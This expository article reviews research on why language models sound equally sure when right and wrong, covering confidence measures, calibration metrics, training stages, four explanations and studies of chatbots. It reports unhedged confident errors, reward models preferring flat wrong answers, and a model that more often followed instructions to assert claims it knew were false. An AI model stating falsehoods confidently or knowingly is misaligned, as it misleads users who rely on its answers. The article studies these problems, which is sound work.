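# Why Language Models' Stated Certainty Is Decoupled from Their Knowledge

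## The mismatch to be explained and four explanations

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them factual questions. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones often sound as sure as the right ones. The explanation involves both how developers train the models and what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

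*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a confident error: "I'm confident the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam." The capital is Dodoma. The sentence "I'm confident the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott" is true and expresses the same confidence, so a reader who knows neither capital can't tell from the wording which sentence is correct.

A language model's stated certainty, meaning how sure its answers sound or how sure it reports being, is "decoupled" from its knowledge if it depends only weakly on how likely the model is to be right. Decoupling is a matter of degree. A tightly coupled model would sound surer on questions it usually gets right than on questions it usually gets wrong, while a fully decoupled model would sound equally sure on both. Decoupling differs from overconfidence, because a model can sound too sure on every question and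 still sound surer when it is right.

### Three meanings of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least three measurable things, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

Users see the wording of an answer. In linguistics, an epistemic marker is a word or phrase that signals how sure a speaker is. Strengtheners, such as "I'm sure" or "undoubtedly", signal certainty, and weakeners, or hedges, such as "perhaps", signal doubt. Readers tend to take a plain statement, with no marker, as certain. Wording is hard to score because the words are vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

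Verbal confidence is the number or category that a model gives when someone asks how confident it is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked for a score from 0 to 10. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had models pick from a scale of phrases such as "Almost certain". Numbers dominate the research because they are easy to collect and to check against results. When Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 publications, 61% of the methods used numbers, and only 19% dealt with markers that occur naturally in the answer. Verbal confidence is generated text that appears only on request, so findings about it are at best indirect evidence of how a model words its answers when no one asks about its confidence.

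Internal confidence does not appear in the answer at all. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a question $q$ and an answer made up of the tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$, the probability of the whole answer is the product

$$P(a_1 \dots a_n \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

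Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens already written. If "Dar es Salaam" takes three tokens with probabilities 0.80, 0.99 and 0.99, the product is 0.78. Long answers score low just because they have more factors, so researchers often take the $n$-th root of the product, here 0.92.

Researchers can also estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question several times. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. It stated each date without hedging, so only the disagreement among them revealed any uncertainty. For longer responses, researchers group the sampled answers by meaning and measure how widely they are spread across the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy.

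These measures can be only weakly related. Zhang and colleagues compared the 0-to-10 score with the token probability of the chosen option, question by question, across 30 openly available models. The correlation averaged 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. They call the score "linguistic confidence", although it is a number the model gives on request, not the wording of its answer.

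Knowledge here means how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, estimate it by asking each question 50 times and taking the share of right answers. Internal confidence can be high even when knowledge is low. A model that gives the wrong answer "Dar es Salaam" 48 times out of 50 has high internal confidence and almost no knowledge. If it added "I'm confident", it would describe its own consistency accurately but still mislead the user. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such cases "honest mistakes". Comparing stated certainty with internal confidence therefore measures something different from comparing it with the truth.

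### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model was right on 70% of the answers it gave at 93% confidence, a gap of 23 percentage points, and on only 44% of those it gave at 75% confidence, a gap of 31 points.

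Models rarely give every answer the same number, so researchers sort answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is one of $M$ bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

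A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence does not follow its knowledge. If it gets 60 of 100 questions right and reports 60% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but a reader can't tell from those reports which 40 answers are wrong. The model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one.

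The Brier score combines both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Four imaginary models, each with 60 right answers out of 100, show how the measures differ:

| What the model reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
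|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 95% for each right answer, 90% for each wrong one | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 30% for the other 50 (15 right) | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The model that reports 95% for its correct answers and 90% for its wrong ones separates them perfectly, but it sounds nearly certain of all of them. Its ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Bins ten points wide group 90% and 95% together, which lowers the ECE from 0.39 to 0.33 without any change in the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

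The Brier scores follow from a result in weather forecasting that *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) takes up. The score equals the calibration error, minus a measure of how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, plus the inherent unpredictability of the outcomes. With 60% of answers right, the unpredictability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all four models. Reporting 90% throughout adds a calibration error of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. Sorting the answers into a 90% group and a 30% group, each with matching accuracy, subtracts 0.09.

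Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use, because AUROC ignores whether stated confidence matches accuracy, whereas Yona and colleagues want evaluators to put discrimination first. Yona and colleagues have the better case on the narrower question of decoupling. Anyone can lower every reported number by 30 points, turning the model that always reports 90% into the one that always reports 60%. That removes the calibration error but doesn't help the user pick out the bad answers.

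Certainty expressed in words needs a separate measure because words like "probably" are not numbers. Ulmer and colleagues use a coefficient that equals 1 when strengtheners accompany only right answers and weakeners only wrong ones, and −1 when the pattern is exactly reversed.

### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model's parameters on a very large collection of text so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. The training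 objective rewards likely text and has no separate term for truth or for whether a sentence's confidence matches what the model can get right.

Next, developers fine-tune the model on example dialogues, which is the first step of post-training. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of questions paired with good answers, and the model learns both the format of an assistant and the tone of the examples. If the sample answers are brisk and unhedged, the training pushes the model to answer the same way, whether or not it could have produced the facts itself.

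To train an assistant on human preferences, developers first have raters compare two or more whole answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. They then train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model, to predict those judgments as a single score. The assistant generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the assistant's parameters toward the answers that scored well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called direct preference optimization. In either case the assistant learns what raters favour, including features that nobody asked them to judge.

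More recent recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, covers pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. Some hold that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training teaches it style. Lambert rejects this as a general account, pointing to the large gains in reasoning that reinforcement learning now brings. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, separates what a model represents internally from how its answer draws on that representation. He found that post-training repaired several models' judgments of whether negated statements were true, but on average worsened their judgments of whether a person or an AI had written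 a text. Neither task involved confidence, but the results make it plausible that training could change the certainty a model states while leaving the underlying information in place.

### Four explanations

One explanation is that models imitate register, the style of language that suits a kind of occasion. Encyclopedias are written in confident statements and forum posts with more hedging, and a model that learns from both will reproduce each style where it belongs. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) says the model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) suspected something similar in *Navigating the Grey Area*, where they added expressions of certainty or doubt to trivia prompts. Models were less accurate with expressions of certainty than with expressions of doubt. In a popular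 pretraining collection, they found expressions of doubt associated with answers and expressions of certainty with questions. A model could copy this pattern without any estimate of its own reliability.

If imitation causes the mismatch, stated certainty should depend more on genre, topic and conversational setting than on how difficult the question is, and base models should already show the mismatch. If a base model hedged in the right places but stopped doing so after post-training, that would count against this explanation.

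Another explanation places the cause later in training, in raters' preferences. If people mark down answers that contain "perhaps" or "I'm not sure", the reward model learns the penalty and the assistant learns to avoid the words. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found signs of this in preference data, but although raters disliked expressions of uncertainty, they did not prefer expressions of certainty to plain statements. This pressure would thus produce flat assertions more readily than "I'm 100% certain". All the reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) showed a related bias, preferring a wrong answer stated directly to one expressed with uncertainty.

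This account predicts that the mismatch grows during post-training and shrinks when developers change only the reward. The second prediction is the better test because many things change between a base model and an assistant, so growth alone cannot show that the raters are responsible. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) takes the more direct approach for verbal confidence by changing how the reward treats reported scores.

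According to the separate-generation explanation, the model's internal activity contains a correctness signal, information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but the process that produces its stated confidence does not use it. Miao and Ungar defend this explanation, arguing that verbal confidence is inaccurate because the model fails to read out information it already has. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated verbal confidence to a small set of components that respond to the model's chosen answer, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

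If a model generates its stated confidence separately from its evaluation of the answer, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read one property from internal activity, should find errors that the stated confidence misses. The experiments in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) fit this prediction. Probes detected that a computation was running on corrupted input, while the reported confidence mostly tracked whether the output looked plausible. In the model Gemma 3 27B, however, Kumaran and colleagues found that a representation of confidence forms just after the answer, before any request for a rating, and later contributes to the reported confidence category. This representation carried information beyond the token probabilities, and the reports reached an AUROC of 0.71. These findings contradict a strong version of separate generation, in which the report has nothing to do with any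 evaluation of the answer, but they leave room for a partial separation.

Under the lack-of-access explanation, the information is missing in the first place. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be unable to fully separate their correct answers from their errors, however well calibrated they are. They note that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

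The strict version of the lack-of-access explanation predicts that no correctness signal can be found, so every probe should score near 0.5. Published values already rule this out for many questions. That leaves a graded version, in which a signal exists but is too weak to flag many of the errors. This version is also hard to test, because a probe may fail simply because it is a poor probe, and one that succeeds may have learned that questions about obscure people tend to go wrong, which is useful but does not detect the error in a particular answer.

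Imitated register and rater preference concern which part of training produced the mismatch, while separate generation and lack of access concern what the model does or cannot do when it answers. Several of the four can therefore hold at once. Pretraining could supply a confident register, raters could strengthen it by penalizing hedges, and the trained model could contain components that produce high confidence whatever the correctness signal shows. Separate generation and lack of access conflict for any single answer, but each may apply to different questions. When a model guesses a different birthday each time, there is evidence of uncertainty that it could have used in its answer, but there may be none when it repeats the same misconception on every attempt.

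## Measurements of how sure answers sound and how often they are right

The most direct way to measure the mismatch is to ask a model questions with known answers, record how sure each answer sounds and check whether it is right. This requires no access to the model's internals. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models that were publicly available between June and November 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of LLaMA-2. They put 284 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, into 49 different prompts, for 125,244 queries in total. One prompt only posed the question. The others asked the model to reason step by step, to express its certainty, or to do both. To sort the answers by how sure they sounded, the researchers read samples and listed 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners that a program could search for.

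About 5% of the answers contained an epistemic marker when the prompt did not ask for one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking directly for expressions of certainty or doubt raised it to 65%. The models could express certainty or doubt, but by default they answered in plain statements whether they were right or wrong.

When markers did appear, they carried some information. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of answers and weakeners in 14%.

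These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the markers separate right answers from wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 20 had a strengthener, and about 10.6 of those were right and 9.4 wrong. Another 14 had a weakener, and about 4.5 of those were right and 9.5 wrong. Among these 34 answers, strengtheners accompanied 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.60. This may overstate how well individual models separate their own answers, because the estimate pools nine models and some of the separation could come from better models using more strengtheners. Nearly all the markers came from prompts that asked for them, so the estimate describes how models use markers when asked to.

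### What readers do with a plain statement

If most answers contain no marker, their effect depends on how users read a plain statement. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a trivia game about the capitals of obscure countries. Participants saw the opening phrase of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer itself, and decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. Each of the 25 participants made 106 of these decisions. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time after a strengthener or a plain statement, and about 10% of the time after a weakener.

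In a second version, the game ran for 50 rounds with feedback, and participants won a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and weakeners only for wrong ones, people learned what the markers meant in about 20 rounds and made the right choice 97% of the time overall. A second group saw five early wrong answers with strengtheners. They relied on wrong but confident answers 73% of the time, and in the later rounds, when Marvin's markers were accurate again, they still chose correctly only 86% of the time. A third group saw five right answers with needless hedges and recovered almost fully, to 98%. The groups were small and all the participants lived in the United States, but the game shows that people can use accurate markers well and that a few confident errors do lasting damage to that ability.

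### Deployed chatbots

The nine models from 2023 are several generations old, and a multiple-choice test is an unusual setting for studying natural hedging. In February 2025, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight chatbots with live web search for the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025). They gave each chatbot an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and their error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

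ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles (67%). It signalled doubt in only 15 responses (7.5%) and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of the 134 errors came with no warning. The test did not ask for confidence, so the result reflects the wording that users see. It is weaker evidence about facts stored in the model, because the task was to find a page on the web. A chatbot whose search returns nothing matching the excerpt has evidence of the failure and could report it. Lack of access to its own likelihood of error is therefore a poor explanation for many of these cases.

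The paid chatbots Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mostly because they answered questions that the free versions declined. Of the eight chatbots, only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The researchers ran each query once, and they note that their task is not typical of what people ask.

In 2026, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of the five grading criteria, transparency, included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the sensitive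 topics. But chatbots repeatedly made subtler errors. They presented outdated figures as current, and several stated rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it.

Counting hedging words would miss both faults. The answer about the UK needed to say where the rule applies, and adding "perhaps" would not have done that. Outdated figures are also a different problem from shaky memory. A model that learned last year's benefit rate thoroughly may give it with high internal confidence every time, and without a search, its stored knowledge may contain no sign that the rate has changed. The lack-of-access explanation is much more plausible for these errors than for a failed web search.

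Developers now publish figures on abstention, the strongest hedge a model can give, in which it declines to answer or says it is unsure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports a test in 12 languages on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model answered "unsure" to 55.2% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 12.1%, the lowest error rate of the models compared. If the remaining 32.7% were right, about 27% of the answers it committed to were wrong, which is still a great improvement on a chatbot that never declines.

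Progress on this measure has not been steady. In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer without looking anything up, so it gives more right and more wrong answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. When it judged the harm to be low, Mythos 5.1 also followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did. Stated certainty therefore depends on a model's readiness to answer and on its instructions, and a developer can change either without changing what the model knows.

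### Comparing wording with internal confidence

All these tests compare stated certainty with the truth. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) instead compares the certainty expressed in an answer's wording with the model's internal confidence, measured by how often its repeated answers agree.

They split a response $R$ to a question $Q$ into its separate claims, or assertions. The decisiveness of an assertion $A$, written $\text{dec}(A)$, is the probability that a reader would give to its being true, judging only from the response. A plain statement scores close to 1 and "I think, but I'm not sure" much lower. A second language model acts as judge and assigns the score. To estimate internal confidence, the researchers ask the model the same question $k = 20$ more times and count how many of the new answers $A_1,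 \dots, A_k$ contradict the original:

$$\text{conf}_M(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when there is a contradiction and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness of the response is 1 minus the average gap between the two quantities over all its assertions:

$$\text{faithfulness}_M(R;Q) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}(R)}\bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}_M(A)\bigr|,$$

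where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the set of assertions in the response.

Suppose a model names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, and in 20 further attempts it gives the same city 12 times and Dodoma 8 times. Its internal confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. The faithfulness of its first answer then depends on how it was worded. The decisiveness scores here are invented but typical:

| Wording of the answer | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
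|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Dar es Salaam." | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "It's probably Dar es Salaam." | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| "I'm not sure, maybe Dar es Salaam." | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The measure penalizes too much hedging as well as too little. It does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Dar es Salaam is wrong in every row, but the plain statement would have scored a perfect 1 if all 20 attempts had named it.

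A simple average of these scores would favour models that are usually confident, because a model that never hedges gets a score equal to its internal confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted answers into ten bands of internal confidence and gave each band equal weight. A model that always answers decisively then scores about 0.5, whatever its typical confidence. On two sets of factual questions, five models from the GPT and Gemini families scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt and never expressed uncertainty, although their repeated answers to some questions conflicted. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and things.

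Gemini Ultra's 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model can score above 0.5 by hedging more, without getting better at placing its hedges. Suppose a model gives every answer the same decisiveness $d$, whatever its confidence. If its internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two is $(d^2 + (1-d)^2)/2$. For $d = 1$ the gap is 0.5, which gives the baseline score. For $d = 0.5$ the gap is 0.25, so a model that hedged every answer to the same middling degree would score 0.75, more than Gemini Ultra. The relation between decisiveness and confidence across answers is better evidence, and Yona and colleagues found it to be weak even in their best cases. The models hedged on some answers they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones firmly.

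The judge is another possible source of error. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, rewrote 300 answers to include hedges whose strength people had already rated. Scores from the 2024 study's decisiveness prompt correlated at only 0.21 with the human ratings, while scores from their revised prompt correlated at 0.67. The error matters little for the 2024 study's main result, because answers without hedges are easy to judge, but it makes the findings about prompted hedges less secure. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* used new human labels of how assertive a text sounds to develop a measurement method with less than half the error rate of earlier methods. It also found a wide gap between how confidently models presented information and how accurate they were.

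With the improved judge, Liu, Yona and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets. Without special instructions, the models again expressed their internal confidence poorly, and generic requests to express uncertainty helped only a little. Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy sometimes made wording a worse guide to internal confidence. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own certainty before wording the answer improved faithfulness by up to 61%. In 83% of comparisons, human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request to hedge. A prompt adds no knowledge, so if it can improve the match, the models already had some usable information about their own consistency. Some of the gain may still come from a general increase in hedging, for the reason given above.

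The improvement did not carry over to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored how sure each step of the working sounded and compared the scores with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The first estimate used the model's hidden activity and token probabilities, and the second used token probabilities alone. For the third, they restarted the model from the same point ten times and counted how often it produced a consistent step. Prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed, and training a model to reason did not by itself bring its wording closer to its internal confidence.

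The three estimates also disagreed about the same text. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on a set of very hard expert questions, average internal confidence was 0.82, 0.61 or 0.70 depending on the method. The wording of the steps averaged 0.55, below all three, so a researcher who used only one method could find it slightly too timid or far too timid. Accuracy gives a firmer point of comparison, and Gani and colleagues report it next to the average decisiveness of the steps for two models:

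| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1-8B: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-8B: decisiveness | QwQ-32B: accuracy | QwQ-32B: decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 63% | 0.83 | 87% | 0.75 |
| Legal reasoning | 76% | 0.67 | 82% | 0.62 |
| Multi-step soft reasoning | 64% | 0.67 | 65% | 0.54 |
| Graduate-level science | 40% | 0.74 | 47% | 0.68 |
| Very hard expert questions | 6% | 0.68 | 11% | 0.55 |

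DeepSeek-R1-8B sounded slightly surer on the expert questions, where it was right 6% of the time, than on legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time. Both models sounded surest on mathematics and science. This is what we would expect if they imitate register, since people state mathematics firmly and discuss legal cases with more qualification, but five datasets are too few to confirm this explanation. The comparison is also imperfect because decisiveness is measured on the steps and accuracy only on the final answer. A solution with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps that are reasonable to state firmly.

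### Whether a marker keeps its meaning

A model could fail every test based on how people interpret markers and still use them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% likely to be right, readers would misunderstand at first, but they could learn what the word meant, as the participants in the Marvin game did.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) instructed seven models, including GPT-4o, to express confidence with markers such as "fairly certain" while answering questions from seven datasets. For each marker, they calculated the share of answers containing it that were right, then used that share as the marker's confidence level in new answers. The average calibration error was 8.17% on new questions from the same dataset and 17.73% on questions from a different dataset. For example, "fairly certain" might go with 80%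 accuracy on general knowledge and 60% on medical questions, so a reader who had learned the phrase's meaning in one setting would be misled in the other.

Liu, Zong and colleagues also asked the models for numerical confidence, which had a calibration error of 16.60%. Within the same dataset, markers had a lower error than numbers for six of the seven models. The comparison favored markers, though, because the researchers worked out each marker's meaning from past accuracy on the same kind of question but took the numbers at face value. The results also suggest that markers separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, which is possible even with a low calibration error, since accuracy was similar from one marker to another. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a frequently used marker with accuracy below 10%, so hardly any phrase was a reliable sign that an answer was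 false.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked the same question about internal confidence, using 13 models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their prompt told models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, so this study also measured wording that models were told to use. They measured internal confidence by repeated sampling and defined a marker's meaning as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it used that marker. Within one dataset these meanings were fairly stable, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across datasets the errors were larger for every model, rising from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5.

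Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on this test, with an error of only 0.12 across datasets, but its markers all had nearly the same meaning. The standard deviation of their values within a dataset was about 8% of the average, so if the average internal confidence were 0.8, a typical marker would be within about 0.06 of it. Markers that mean nearly the same thing carry over well to new tasks because there are few differences between them to preserve. Other models' markers had wider spreads, up to 29% of the average, and in general less stable meanings.

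The order of the markers was more stable than their exact values. For most of the models, markers that went with higher confidence on one dataset tended to do so on others, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more. Much of this agreement came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged answers, because Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. When they left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B. These models can often distinguish cases that need a hedge from cases that don't, but their choice between "probably" and "possibly" means much less. In ordinary use, when no one asks them to hedge, nearly every answer comes without a hedge, so even the more reliable distinction mostly disappears.

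Ulmer and colleagues found that conversational context and subject area strongly influenced how five commercial models expressed uncertainty. By their coefficient, the models' use of uncertainty markers ranged from perfect to running against correctness, and calibration errors reached 44%. Variation this large makes it hard to treat a model's calibration as one fixed property.

### Reported scores across thirty models

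Confidence that a model reports as a number can be measured without a judge or word list. The largest comparison of these numbers with internal confidence is the August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 30 models, eight classification tasks and two tasks with free-form answers. It used semantic entropy as the internal measure for the free-form answers.

The correlation between internal and reported confidence averaged 0.135 across individual answers. It was 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues first averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt. Models and tasks with high internal confidence tend to have high reported confidence too, so a chart of averages looks encouraging. But a user deciding whether to trust one answer needs scores that distinguish between answers within a task, where the correlation nearly disappears.

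Zhang and colleagues attributed much of this to models using too few distinct scores. Many models give 8, 9 or 10 to almost everything, which leaves too little variation to track any other measure. Larger base models used more varied scores and showed a closer relation between the two measures. Larger instruction-tuned models, which have gone through post-training, showed no such gain, partly because their internal probabilities were also packed close to 1. More varied scores ranked the answers better but tended to lie further from the internal probabilities in absolute terms.

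The relation also seemed closer on easier tasks, but the evidence is weak. Across all eight tasks, the trend was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). It became significant only when the researchers removed a task about humorous misspellings of names, on which the models did badly but their two confidence measures agreed unusually well. Within individual models, the trend was positive in 20 of 29 cases, but the average was small and uncertain. The relation is probably closer on easier tasks, but a user couldn't rely on this for a given model.

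In the prompt experiments, criticism, approval and irrelevant text placed before the question each raised reported confidence and weakened its relation to internal confidence. Telling the model to base the score on its own internal probabilities brought no significant improvement. Irrelevant text should not raise a score that is simply read from an internal quantity, but it would raise one that partly reflects the tone of the conversation. These results fit both imitated register and separate generation, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

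The scores are still useful for choosing among answers. In a small demonstration with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and chose the final answer by vote. Counting every vote equally gave 73.1% accuracy. Weighting each vote by one of three verbal levels, from "uncertain" to "very confident", gave 75.3%, and weighting by the 0-to-10 score gave 78.3%. The gain means that right answers to a question tended to have higher scores than wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat the result as an illustration from a single model, but noise would not easily produce a gain of five points.

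Stated certainty is therefore only partly decoupled from knowledge, and the extent depends on whether the model is asked for its confidence. When it isn't asked, it mostly produces plain statements, and a signal that almost never varies can't separate right answers from wrong ones, however much the model knows. When it is asked, its confidence markers and numbers do favour right answers, but by too small a margin to protect a user from most errors. They also overstate confidence, as the 47% error rate among answers with strengtheners shows, and a prompt can push them higher still. Measurements of answers alone can't show whether the model lacks good information about its errors or has that information and leaves it out of the answer, since either would produce weak and inflated scores like these.

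## Mathematical arguments about what training rewards

Mathematics can partly explain why an unsure model answers without expressing doubt. Developers train models toward explicit objectives, so we can work out how a model that met those objectives would behave. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues) does this for hallucinations, which it defines as plausible but false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises the argument and adds experiments. Part of the argument concerns pretraining, and the rest concerns the tests developers use to judge finished models.

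### Errors from predicting text well

Any language model can double as a detector of false statements. Take a finite collection of plausible texts and divide it into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The model gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$. Call $x$ valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. To score this detector, draw half the test cases from the distribution $p$ that supplies the training data, which contains only valid texts, and half evenly from the errors. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") for its misclassification rate and $\text{err}$ for the chance that the model writes an error when it generates text. Kalai and colleagues prove that

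$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the texts above the threshold.

The detector can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Each accepted error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test but more than $1/|E|$ of what the model writes, so its share of the output is more than twice its share of the test. The model gives each rejected valid text a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together these texts take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of its output. If $\delta$ is small, the model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does, and whatever part of that total doesn't go to valid texts must go to errors.

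Suppose the texts state 100 people's birthdays, none of which appear in the training data. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 false ones. A model that has learned only the format gives each of the 36,500 statements a probability of 1/36,500, just under the threshold of 1/36,400. No statement is above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$ and the detector rejects everything. It is therefore wrong on the valid half of the test, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 0.5$. The bound is 1 − 100/36,400, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

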